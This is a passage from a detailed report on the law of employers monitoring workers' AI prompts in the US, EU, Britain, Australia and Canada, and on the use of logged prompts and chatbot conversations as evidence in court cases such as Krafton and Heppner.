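Outside these protected subjects, an American employer can usually dismiss a worker over a prompt, even if the software or the reviewer got it wrong. Employment is at will in every state except Montana, where employers need good cause after a probation period. BT lost at a British tribunal partly because its managers handled Jack Caird's case badly. An at-will worker in his position generally could not have brought a claim on the grounds of an unfair process alone.

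Some workers have more protection against dismissal. Most union contracts require just cause, and an arbitrator can consider whether the flag was right, whether the worker knew the rule and whether the employer treated others the same way. Many government employees have a right to hear the allegation and respond before they lose their jobs. Most states also let workers sue if an employer dismisses them for a reason that violates public policy, such as refusing to break the law.

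These limits make the high false-positive rates in prompt monitoring a bigger problem in the United States than in countries where a dismissal needs a fair reason. A US employer that mistakenly dismisses someone over a test card number probably hasn't broken a law.

### States that require notice

Four north-eastern states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York, Connecticut and Delaware wrote their laws with phones, email and web use in mind, but their wording should usually be broad enough to cover AI prompts.

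| State | What the employer has to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Connecticut** (1998) | Give written notice in advance of the types of monitoring; a posted notice counts | Up to $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 |
| **Delaware** (2001) | Show a notice each day the worker uses company email or internet, or get one notice acknowledged | $100 per violation |
| **New York** (2022) | Give written notice on hiring, get it acknowledged, and post a notice | Up to $500 for a first offence, rising to $3,000 |
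| **Maine** (2026) | Tell workers before monitoring and in writing every year, and tell applicants at interview | Fines |

The penalties are small for a large company, and a general notice is normally enough. A worker in New York may be told that the employer monitors "internet usage" but not that a reviewer can read their Copilot chats. New York also exempts software that manages the type or volume of email or internet traffic, if it doesn't target individuals and serves only to maintain or protect the system. Some data loss prevention software might qualify, but a tool that compiles a history of one worker's flags probably wouldn't.

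Maine's law goes further than the others because it also bans some monitoring (Fisher Phillips, *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance*). Governor Janet Mills let it become law without signing it in January 2026, effective that summer (Gilligan, Silver and colleagues, *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*). It covers both public and private employers (Vorys, *Workplace Electronic Monitoring Becomes a "Maine" Issue for Employers*, 2026). Employers can't use audiovisual monitoring in a worker's home or car unless the job requires it (Cardman, *Maine Passes Employer Surveillance Law*, 2026). This ban wouldn't stop an employer from logging the typed prompts of someone who works from home. Workers can also refuse to install monitoring apps on their own devices (Manatt, *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York*).

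### California

California gives workers rights over the records their employers keep. Since 1 January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger businesses, including those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. The employer has to tell staff what personal information it collects and why. Staff can ask for a copy, correct mistakes and, with many exceptions, have data deleted. The employer can't punish them for asking and normally has 45 days to respond.

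A worker could use this to ask for their logged prompts. They could also ask for any insider-risk score their employer has given them, since the state's attorney general said in 2022 that inferences a business draws about someone count as personal information. The employer might resist by citing security or trade secrets.

New regulations under the same Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, require businesses to assess the risks before they start using software to infer things such as a worker's performance, reliability or behaviour from systematic observation. Insider-risk scoring seems to fit that description closely. Businesses that were already doing such scoring when the regulations took effect have until the end of 2027 to assess it.

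The regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, including those about pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal. Employers will have to tell workers beforehand, explain how the system works if asked and, in some cases, let them opt out. A decision falls outside these rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The rules would cover an employer that lets a score trigger a suspension, and probably one whose manager approves every suspension without reviewing it. Blocking a worker from pasting text into ChatGPT probably isn't a significant decision.

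Separate civil rights regulations have applied since 1 October 2025. They clarify that the state's ban on discrimination at work covers automated systems, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years. The rules could help a worker who suspects that a harassment classifier flags their dialect more often than other people's.

### Other state bills

In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version in 2026, which may since have become law. Two other California bills, AB 1221 and AB 1331, would have regulated workplace surveillance more directly, but neither reached Newsom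 in 2025.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and dismissal, and has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. These rules would not cover an employer that only stores prompts, but they probably would cover one that used an AI-generated risk score to decide whom to discipline.

### A prompt comparing colleagues' pay

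Suppose four colleagues tell a customer service worker what they earn. The worker types all five salaries into the company's Copilot, asks whether the women earn less than the men, and asks for help with a joint message to the boss. The software flags the prompt because it contains names and financial details.

Employers can probably log what staff type into workplace AI tools without breaking the law. Federal privacy law is unlikely to prevent it if the employer has told staff about the logging, and in New York the employer should have an acknowledged notice on file. A reviewer who opens a flagged prompt during a routine check isn't spying on protected activity, but one who searches the logs for "pay gap" after hearing complaints might be.

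The reviewer should close the flag. The workers discussed their own pay and planned to raise it together, which is a very clear case of protected concerted activity. If the reviewer tells the boss and the boss asks the worker who shared their salary, the questioning may itself be unlawful. In December 2025 a labour board judge ruled that Motorola Solutions had illegally fired a worker for lying about such conversations, because she had no obligation to answer a manager's questions about them (*Motorola Worker's Lies About Pay Talks Shielded, NLRB Judge Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

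The answer changes with a few details:

- If the worker got the salaries by opening a payroll file without permission, the employer could probably discipline them for that, provided it would treat anyone else who opened the file the same way. Motorola was investigating leaked payroll data when it questioned its employee, and still lost, because it dismissed her for lying about protected conversations.
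- If the worker is a supervisor, the National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect them. Laws against sex discrimination still might, but they are much easier to use once the worker has complained to the employer and not just to Copilot.
- If the worker wanted the comparison only for their own pay negotiation, the group element is weaker. The earlier conversations with colleagues would still be protected.
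- If the worker used a personal ChatGPT account, the employer could enforce a general ban on putting company data into outside tools. It would have trouble arguing that wages which workers had told each other were company data.

A manager who wants to get rid of the worker is unlikely to cite the prompt as the reason. The worker has six months to file a charge with the labour board, and the log could be the best evidence that the manager had seen the salaries.

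## What does the law require in Europe, Britain and other countries?

An employer in the European Union or Britain needs a good reason to monitor prompts, and telling staff about it isn't enough. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to logged prompts, flags and insider-risk scores, and to usage analytics that list people by name. Records that use codes instead of names are still covered if someone can reverse the codes. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

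### The GDPR's tests

#### A legal basis

Employers in Europe can rarely rely on workers' consent to monitoring, as US employers often do. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if the person can refuse without suffering for it, and few workers can safely refuse their employer. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities until 2018, concluded in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work that employers can't base most monitoring on consent. So when workers accept the notice for a company ChatGPT account, the employer has informed them but probably hasn't obtained valid consent.

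A bank that has to record communications about clients' orders can rely on that legal obligation to justify monitoring. Most private employers would instead rely on their "legitimate interests", such as protecting customers' data. The interest has to be real, the monitoring has to be necessary for it, and the workers' rights must not outweigh it. Workers can also object to the monitoring. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a council such as Eindhoven's would normally need a basis in public law.

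#### Necessity and less intrusive methods

An employer has to choose the least intrusive method that achieves its purpose. To find out whether staff use their Copilot licences, it can count messages without reading them. To find unapproved AI agents, it can use a detector that Canale and Soulis offer, which checks each computer every hour and never reads content. An employer looking for harassment has a weaker case for reading prompts than for reading Teams messages, because colleagues don't receive an insult typed to a chatbot.

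The Working Party discussed an example close to prompt monitoring, in which an employer uses data loss prevention software to check outgoing emails and someone investigates each one it flags. The employer has a legitimate reason, but a false positive can lead to someone reading a harmless, perhaps personal, email. The Working Party therefore recommended telling staff exactly which rules the software applies and warning the sender in time to cancel the email. Under the same approach, the customer service worker with the card number would see a warning in the browser before the prompt is sent.

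Most insiders mean no harm, and a worker who knows the rules is less likely to break them by accident. That favors publishing the rules, although a security team might reasonably worry that doing so helps deliberate thieves get around them.

The Working Party also considered equipment that decrypts staff's web traffic to look for threats, as the network gateways that read prompts have to do. It considered monitoring everything staff do online disproportionate. If some decryption is strictly necessary, it said, the employer should:

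- set the equipment to keep no log unless it detects an incident
- consider leaving out private webmail, online banking and health sites
- let people ask for a review when the equipment blocks them
- offer unmonitored access for private use, such as free wifi.

The last suggestion would work well for AI, since a worker with a health question could then ask a personal chatbot on their own phone. The Working Party also preferred that employers block a banned website rather than monitor everyone who might visit it. By that reasoning, an employer that prohibits the public version of ChatGPT should block the site instead of recording what people type there.

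Blocking an AI assistant doesn't help if the employer wants staff to use it. The Working Party wanted workers to be able to mark some spaces in online office tools, such as calendar appointments, as private. It wanted employers to stay out of those spaces except in unusual circumstances. Claude's incognito mode doesn't meet that standard, because administrators can still see the chats until Anthropic deletes them.

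#### Sensitive subjects

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An employer relying on legitimate interests to collect it must also fall under one of a short list of exceptions, such as needing the information to defend a legal claim.

This is a serious problem for an employer that stores every prompt, because some workers will mention an illness or ask about joining a union. In practice, regulators don't treat an email archive as illegal just because someone once mentioned a health problem in it. But an employer that searches its logs for health terms, or asks a reviewer to read everything, would find it much harder to argue that it found the information by chance.

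#### Notice, assessment and deletion

Workers have to know that monitoring takes place, why, and who receives the data. The Working Party wanted employers to make the policy easy to find and to review it at least once a year, checking whether the monitoring works and whether a less invasive method has become available. It also recommended involving a representative sample of employees, because IT staff often write these policies and think mainly about security.

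The employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. In it, the employer describes the monitoring, assesses whether it is necessary, and sets out how it will reduce the risks. If the risks stay high, the employer must consult the data protection authority before the monitoring starts. In separate guidelines, the Working Party gave systematic monitoring of staff's internet activity as an example that probably needs an assessment, so prompt logging probably does too.

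The employer can keep the records only as long as it needs them, and a vendor's default setting is a poor justification for keeping them longer. Unless the employer chooses otherwise, Purview keeps matched messages for a year and Anthropic keeps transcripts of some agent sessions for six years. A company that investigates its alerts within a month would struggle to explain why it needs the transcripts for six years.

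Reusing the records for another purpose can also be unlawful. The Working Party gives monitoring employees' performance with a system meant to protect property as an example of illegitimate reuse. An employer that introduced prompt logging to prevent leaks would therefore take a legal risk if it later searched the logs for evidence that someone was lazy.

#### Decisions made by software

The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Dismissal and suspension without pay clearly have such effects. Blocking someone for a week from pasting text into an AI app probably doesn't, unless the person can't do their job without it.

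Having a person approve whatever the software suggests may not exempt an employer from the restriction on automated decisions. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to an insider-risk score if managers routinely discipline whoever scores highest.

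Workers can also ask for a copy of their data, which the employer must normally provide within a month. In a February 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the court said that a person affected by an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the software actually applied, and that a formula alone is not enough. Microsoft's general list of what raises an insider-risk score probably wouldn't be enough either, because workers couldn't tell from it which of their own activities affected their score.

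#### Fines for monitoring staff

The best-known fines concern other kinds of monitoring, but the facts are similar enough to be useful. The French regulator fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in 2023 over data from warehouse workers' handheld scanners, according to Gelman and colleagues. The scanners were ordinary work tools, but the company also used them to measure how fast people worked. An employer could do the same with an AI assistant it bought for drafting emails.

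The clothing chain H&M paid a €35.3 million fine in 2020 after managers at its Nuremberg site kept notes on employees' health, time off and family problems. The notes came to light when a mistake made them visible on a network drive. An archive of employees' AI prompts could contain similar details without any manager writing them down.

Regulators have fined smaller employers too. In December 2024, the French regulator fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring, including software that measured inactivity and took regular screenshots. In 2025, Italy's regulator fined the Lombardy regional government €50,000 over its handling of staff data, including logs of web browsing.

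### The Bărbulescu case

The European Convention on Human Rights, which covers 46 countries including Britain, also protects workers' private life and correspondence. The leading case on workplace messages is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in September 2017.

At his employer's request, Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week, then confronted him with 45 pages of them, including intimate exchanges with his fiancée and messages to his brother. It dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

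A smaller panel of the court sided with Romania in 2016, and the Working Party cited that ruling in its opinion. Three months after the opinion, the court's Grand Chamber reversed it by 11 votes to 6. The judges held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They said national courts should consider:

- whether the employer told the worker beforehand that it might monitor messages, and how
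- how much it monitored, for how long, how many people saw the results, and whether it recorded only the traffic or also the content
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which have to be stronger for reading content
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the worker as a result, and whether the employer used the results for its stated purpose
- whether there were safeguards, in particular to stop the employer reading content without prior notice.

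The Romanian courts had failed to check several of these points, including whether Bărbulescu knew that the company could read what he wrote.

The court weighs these factors together, so an employer that does badly on one can still win. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras without prior notice, because the employer reasonably suspected serious theft and filmed for only ten days. The convention binds governments, not private companies, so a worker normally has to sue the employer in a national court first.

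The most important distinction for prompts is between traffic and content. Usage analytics record traffic, while an archive records the prompts themselves, which may contain more private thoughts than messages to colleagues. But the company's assistant is a work tool, so employers have better reasons to check what workers type into it than to read their messages to a fiancée.

### What works councils and unions can stop

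In several EU countries, an employer also has to involve staff representatives before it starts monitoring.

#### Germany

German workers have the strongest position. Where they have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology for monitoring behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. According to Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), the rule covers any system that is objectively capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. When staff use AI programs on the employer's devices, the employer can see who used them, when and how often, which is enough to require the works council's agreement.

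The Hamburg labour court considered the opposite situation in January 2024. An employer had published guidelines allowing staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools through a web browser. Staff had to open private accounts at their own expense to do so, according to Littler, whose lawyers obtained the ruling. The works council asked for an interim order forcing the company to withdraw the guidelines and ban the tools (Loschelder, 2024).

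The court refused because it considered the guidelines to be rules about how people do their work, on which a works council has no say. SKW Schwarz reports that the technology rule didn't apply either, because ChatGPT wasn't installed on the company's systems. The browser recorded visits to the site, but it did so for every website. According to Bird & Bird's *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils*, the court saw no risk that staff would feel under surveillance, because they used ChatGPT voluntarily and through private accounts.

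The ruling would probably not help an employer that provides Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise, because those products give the employer access to logs. It came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, so other courts may disagree. Under the ruling, an employer that buys a secure enterprise account has to negotiate with the works council, while one that leaves staff to use consumer accounts may not have to. The second employer can't read its workers' chats, but its data is more likely to leak.

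Works councils have further rights when software helps to choose people. According to Covington (2026), a separate rule can require the council's approval for an AI tool that filters employees for redundancy, but it typically doesn't cover an assistant that answers questions and drafts text.

An agreement with the works council doesn't make monitoring lawful by itself. In December 2024, the EU Court of Justice decided a case about a German company that had moved staff data into Workday's human resources software under a works agreement. It ruled that such agreements must meet the GDPR's tests and that judges can review them fully. Many smaller workplaces have no works council, but their staff are still legally protected. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer couldn't use the results of a hidden keylogger to justify dismissing a web developer, because the employer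 had no concrete suspicion of serious misconduct when it installed the software.

#### France and Italy

French companies with at least 50 staff have to consult their employee committee before they introduce new technology or a means of monitoring staff. The committee can bring in an expert but can't veto the plan. In February 2025, however, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because the company had begun piloting them before the committee had given its opinion. French law also forbids employers from collecting personal information about workers through a system the workers haven't been told about.

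In Italy, Article 4 of the Workers' Statute of 1970 requires employers to get a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate before using a tool that makes it possible to monitor workers remotely. They may use it only for organisational or production needs, safety at work or the protection of company assets. A 2015 reform exempted the tools that workers use to do their jobs. Copilot itself might be exempt, but software that the employer adds to flag Copilot prompts probably wouldn't be.

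Article 8 of the same law bars employers from investigating workers' political, religious or union opinions, or anything else irrelevant to their ability to do the job. Reading many prompts could easily breach this, even if the reviewer was looking for something else.

### When the EU AI Act treats monitoring as high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" uses, which include AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. The Act covers only software that infers its results, such as a machine-learning classifier for harassment, so it probably doesn't cover a detector that checks card numbers with a fixed formula.

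The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the rule. The Commission interprets the rule broadly, as covering systematic monitoring or evaluation even if it has no effect on pay or other terms of the contract. "Behaviour" includes whether workers follow workplace rules or might break them, and the Commission gives employee risk profiling as an example, which is close to a description of an insider-risk score.

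However, the Commission leaves out AI that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets, or only to meet outside legal requirements, such as logging transactions to detect market abuse. The vendor of an insider-risk tool could argue that the tool exists to protect company data, which is reasonable if it only blocks leaks. The argument is much weaker if the tool starts scoring people after a poor performance review, looks for harassment, or feeds its results into disciplinary decisions.

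Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose the vendor gives it, so the wording of the vendor's product documents matters. An employer that starts using a security tool to judge staff may take on the vendor's legal duties. Vendors can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts, because the Commission treats components that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

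Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that monitoring tools based on behavioural scoring therefore don't qualify for the exemption.

Under the Commission's approach, a system that flags possible mistakes only to the worker, for example before they send information to the wrong person, is not high-risk if it isn't designed to push people to work harder. A tool that privately warns a customer service worker about a card number would therefore be outside the strict rules, but it could become high-risk if it sent the warning to a manager or showed the worker's prompts on a compliance dashboard.

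The guidelines are a draft and aren't binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means.

#### What high-risk status would change

Vendors of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document how the system works and state its accuracy in the instructions. This could force monitoring vendors to publish some error rates they now keep private, although a rate measured on the vendor's own test data wouldn't show how well the system performs on an employer's prompts.

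Employers have to assign competent people to oversee the system, and they have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They also have to inform workers and their representatives before using it at work, but the Act doesn't require the representatives to agree.

#### The new dates

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The EU said it postponed the requirements because technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

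The rules will apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Vendors often update monitoring software, so whether the rules apply will largely depend on which updates count as significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The Digital Omnibus also softened employers' duty to train staff, from ensuring that they have enough "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly, to taking measures to support it. An employer that disciplines people for careless prompts would still be wise to train them first.

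Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it probably doesn't cover Purview's rating of messages as positive or negative, which relies on text. The GDPR already applies to that rating, even if the AI Act's dates change.

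### Britain

British data protection law sets similar tests to the EU's, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces them. In its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO tells employers to identify a legal basis, which will rarely be consent, choose the least intrusive method and explain the monitoring clearly. The ICO accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime. The guidance isn't law, but an employer that ignored it would find it hard to defend itself.

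In 2020, Barclays installed software that measured how long staff worked at their desks. Gelman and colleagues report that managers at first saw only anonymous data, but that the bank later extended the tool to track individuals. An employer that promises to look only at totals for AI use could also start tracking individuals later.

Under Britain's separate interception law, regulations from 2018 allow a business to monitor communications on its own systems without consent for certain purposes, including checking for unauthorised use. The business must make all reasonable efforts to tell users about the monitoring. The regulations may cover a gateway that reads prompts, but the employer would still have to comply with data protection law.

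British rules on automated decisions are now looser than the EU's. Employers can generally use software alone to make significant decisions if they tell the worker, let them respond and offer a human review on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data.

#### Dismissal

A British employer that dismisses someone over a prompt needs a fair reason and a fair process. In misconduct cases, tribunals ask whether the employer genuinely believed the worker was guilty, had reasonable grounds and investigated properly. They then ask whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses. BT lost the case Jack Caird brought against it largely because its managers drew too many conclusions from the messages alone.

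Employees normally need two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. From 1 January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 reduces this to six months, so many more people will be able to challenge a dismissal based on a flag. Workers who say they lost their jobs for whistleblowing, union activity or a discriminatory reason don't need any minimum service.

#### The 2026 consultation

The UK government has considered going further. Its consultation, *Make Work Pay* (2026), ran from 8 July to 30 September and covered England, Wales and Scotland. It defines workplace monitoring technologies, with or without AI, broadly enough to include prompt logging. But the examples it asked employers and workers about include keystroke logging, location tracking and webcams, and not reading what people type to an AI assistant.

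Estimates of how many employers use any such technology range from 20% to 85%. The government cites a 2025 survey in which one in three managers said their organisation monitored staff's digital activity. In ICO research from 2023, one in five members of the public thought an employer had monitored them. Monitoring may have increased, but the two figures aren't comparable because one comes from managers and the other from the public.

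The government set out three options:

| Option | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **A. Statutory code of practice** | Set standards that tribunals take into account; they could adjust compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignored them | Has legal force only when a worker brings another claim, such as unfair dismissal |
| **B. Duty to consult and negotiate** | Require talks with a union or elected representatives before monitoring begins | Hard to apply to technology that changes gradually; a burden on small firms |
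| **C. Non-statutory guidance** | Explain existing law and good practice | Employers can ignore it |

Under option A, a worker who won £10,000 for unfair dismissal could get up to £2,500 more, but the code would provide nothing for a worker who kept their job while a manager read their prompts.

Option B would give staff more influence, but not a veto, because the two sides would only have to try to agree. The law would also have to define when a change to software the employer has already bought requires new talks. For example, if an AI vendor extends its logging from chats to agent sessions, as Anthropic did, the employer may end up with more monitoring without having made a new decision.

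The government stated no preference and said that doing nothing was also a legitimate outcome. According to Birketts, the government will say in its formal response whether it intends to act, which option it has chosen and when that option would take effect.

### New South Wales and Ontario

In the Australian state of New South Wales, the Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 normally requires employers to give staff 14 days' written notice before monitoring their computer use. The notice must say what will be monitored, how, and whether monitoring will be continuous. The employer also needs a policy that staff can reasonably be expected to know and understand, and secret surveillance requires a magistrate's permission. The Act does little to limit monitoring to what is necessary, so an employer that follows the procedure can read a lot. Staff may not realise that a general policy on "internet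 use" covers their prompts. Hatfield (2026), in *Workplace Privacy*, writes that employees are often surprised to learn that investigators can read their prompts. According to Hatfield, recent investigations have checked prompts for offensive content, misuse of confidential material and signs that someone planned to take the employer's work with them when they left. He names no cases, and he works for Infotrust, an Australian security company that sells related services.

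In the Canadian province of Ontario, employers with 25 or more staff have needed a written policy since October 2022 that says whether they electronically monitor staff and, if so, how, in what circumstances and why. But the law doesn't limit the monitoring or what employers do with the results, and Canada's federal privacy law doesn't cover most private-sector employees there. Public employees can have more protection. In 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada decided a case about two Ontario teachers who had kept a private log of their complaints about work in a personal online account. Their principal found it open on a classroom laptop and photographed it, and the school board reprimanded the teachers. The court held that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches applies to teachers at Ontario's public school boards, and it left in place a ruling in the two teachers' favour.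 A teacher who drafted a grievance in a personal chatbot account on a school laptop could make a similar argument, but the case would be weaker if the account belonged to the school.

### Could an employer read every prompt?

Purview can send reviewers every prompt that staff type into AI apps, and Microsoft suggests this setting to organisations that want to learn how people use AI. An ordinary employer in the EU would find this setting very hard to justify.

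Learning how staff use AI is a legitimate aim, but reading everything they type isn't necessary for it. The employer could look at usage counts, run a survey, or ask volunteers to share some of their prompts. The Working Party suggested sampling as an alternative to continuous monitoring. Some prompts would also concern health or union matters, and no obvious exception would allow a reviewer to read them.

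The employer would do badly on most of the Bărbulescu factors too. The monitoring would cover content instead of traffic, include everyone and have no end date. Reviewers in the Investigator role would see real names. Giving notice would help, but staff would then type more carefully, so the employer would learn less about how they really use AI. A German works council could refuse to agree, and an Italian employer would probably need a union agreement or the inspectorate's permission.

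The AI Act might not apply at all if the employer sets no conditions, because the software then passes every message to a person and doesn't need a classifier to choose them. This is the most intrusive setting, but it could fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, which cover software used to evaluate people, while a narrower policy that uses AI to flag harassment could fall under them. The GDPR and the works council rules would apply to both.

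A British employer would face much the same objections under data protection law. In New South Wales and Ontario, a private employer could probably carry out the monitoring if its notice or policy described it properly.

The employer would have a better case in Europe if it had evidence that one person was leaking client files. It could then read that person's prompts from the relevant weeks, limit access to one or two investigators, and delete anything unrelated to the leak. Reading the whole department's prompts in the hope of finding a suspect would be much harder to defend.

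## Can logged prompts be used in court?

Logged prompts can be used in court in much the same way as emails, and either side in a lawsuit can usually demand them if they are relevant. US courts have protected some AI chats from disclosure, mostly those that people used to prepare their own cases. A worker who plans a lawsuit in the employer's AI tool has a weaker claim to that protection, though no court seems to have ruled on this yet.

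### How a prompt becomes evidence

Suppose the customer service worker loses their job after complaining about discrimination, and a lawyer writes to the company threatening to sue. Under US law, both sides have to preserve relevant records once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. The company would normally issue a legal hold, which suspends the usual deletion of chats. For the worker, clearing the history of a personal ChatGPT account at this point could be a serious mistake.

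A federal judge can take action against a party that fails to take reasonable care of electronic records and loses them, if they can't be replaced. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, require a finding that it meant to keep them from its opponent. A company whose chats were deleted on a normal 30-day schedule before anyone expected a lawsuit has probably done nothing wrong.

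Courts can also order AI vendors to keep chats. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order covered consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

Each side then asks the other for documents. The lawyers usually agree on whose records to search, and for which dates and words. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, describes such a search in a worker's discrimination case against her former employer in Michigan. The company searched the records of four people over 25 months and handed over almost 4,000 pages.

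If a company uses Copilot, a search like this would normally bring up a manager's prompts about the worker as well as the emails.

Requests for AI records are not yet widespread in workplace disputes, according to Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026), but lawyers for both workers and employers are working out how to get them.

### How prompts can help either side

Morrison Foerster gives the example of a manager who asks an AI tool how to dismiss a pregnant employee without getting sued. Even if the manager had a lawful reason for the dismissal, the employee's lawyer could use the question to argue that the manager was trying to hide bias. An employer could likewise argue that a worker who asked ChatGPT for "a playbook to pursue a discrimination claim" had made up the claim.

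A prompt about a lawsuit doesn't prove much by itself. A manager who asks how to avoid a lawsuit may be trying to obey the law, and a worker who has suffered discrimination has good reason to ask how to bring a claim. A prompt is stronger evidence if the person then did what they had discussed with the chatbot.

The dates of logged prompts can matter as much as their wording. If the employer says a worker complained only after getting a bad review, the log might show that the worker drafted the complaint a month before the review.

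#### The Krafton case

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind *Subnautica*, for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract let the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, keep running it unless Krafton had cause to dismiss them.

In spring 2025 Krafton forecast that a sequel would trigger a payment of about $192 million. A colleague warned Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, that dismissing the three for cause probably wouldn't cancel the payment. Kim then asked ChatGPT, and its answer was that the payment would be difficult to cancel.

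At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to renegotiate the payment or take over the studio. ChatGPT also drafted a plan in case the talks failed, which included locking down the publishing rights and preparing material for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations over the next month.

Krafton dismissed all three on 1 July, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. During the lawsuit it argued instead that the founders had secretly stepped back from their jobs and that all three had downloaded company data. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Will, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, found that these new reasons were a pretext and ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill.

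Will relied on the forecasts and on messages in which Kim called the contract a bad deal, as well as on the ChatGPT sessions. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) concludes that the sessions strengthened the evidence of a financial motive, which seems about right.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the payment. The deletion didn't hide much, because he had told one colleague on Slack what ChatGPT answered and sent another the strategy it wrote. Romanek, in *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)*, writes that the deletions raised further concerns about intent and the preservation of evidence. The judge mentioned the deletions in a footnote but didn't rely on them to find a pretext.

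Most American workers have no contract like this one, but pretext is also central to many discrimination and retaliation cases, so a manager's chats could matter there in the same way.

### When US courts protect AI chats

Two protections can allow a party to withhold a chat from the other side in a lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares because they expect a lawsuit, such as notes on strategy. A client can lose the privilege by sharing the communication with almost any outsider, but work product generally loses its protection only if it reaches the opponent or is likely to.

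#### Two rulings in February 2026

Bradley Heppner, a finance executive charged with defrauding investors, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected them.

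The attorney-client privilege claim failed because Claude isn't a lawyer and the chats weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on users' chats and pass data to third parties, including regulators. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff thought Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. The work-product claim failed because the lawyers hadn't asked for the reports and the reports didn't reflect their strategy.

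On the day Rakoff first announced his decision, Patti reached the opposite result in the Michigan discrimination case. The worker, Sohyon Warner, was representing herself and had used ChatGPT to help draft court filings. Her former employer asked for everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. According to Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?*, the employer argued that protecting the chats would in effect treat ChatGPT as an attorney.

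Patti refused the employer's request for Warner's ChatGPT chats mainly because it was filed after the deadline. He also found that the chats were irrelevant or at best marginal, and that the work-product rule protected them anyway. He reasoned that Warner hadn't given up that protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs "are tools, not persons", and she hadn't shown her work to an opponent. Patti applied the same principle to the employer when he refused to give Warner its lawyers' internal investigation reports.

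#### Later rulings

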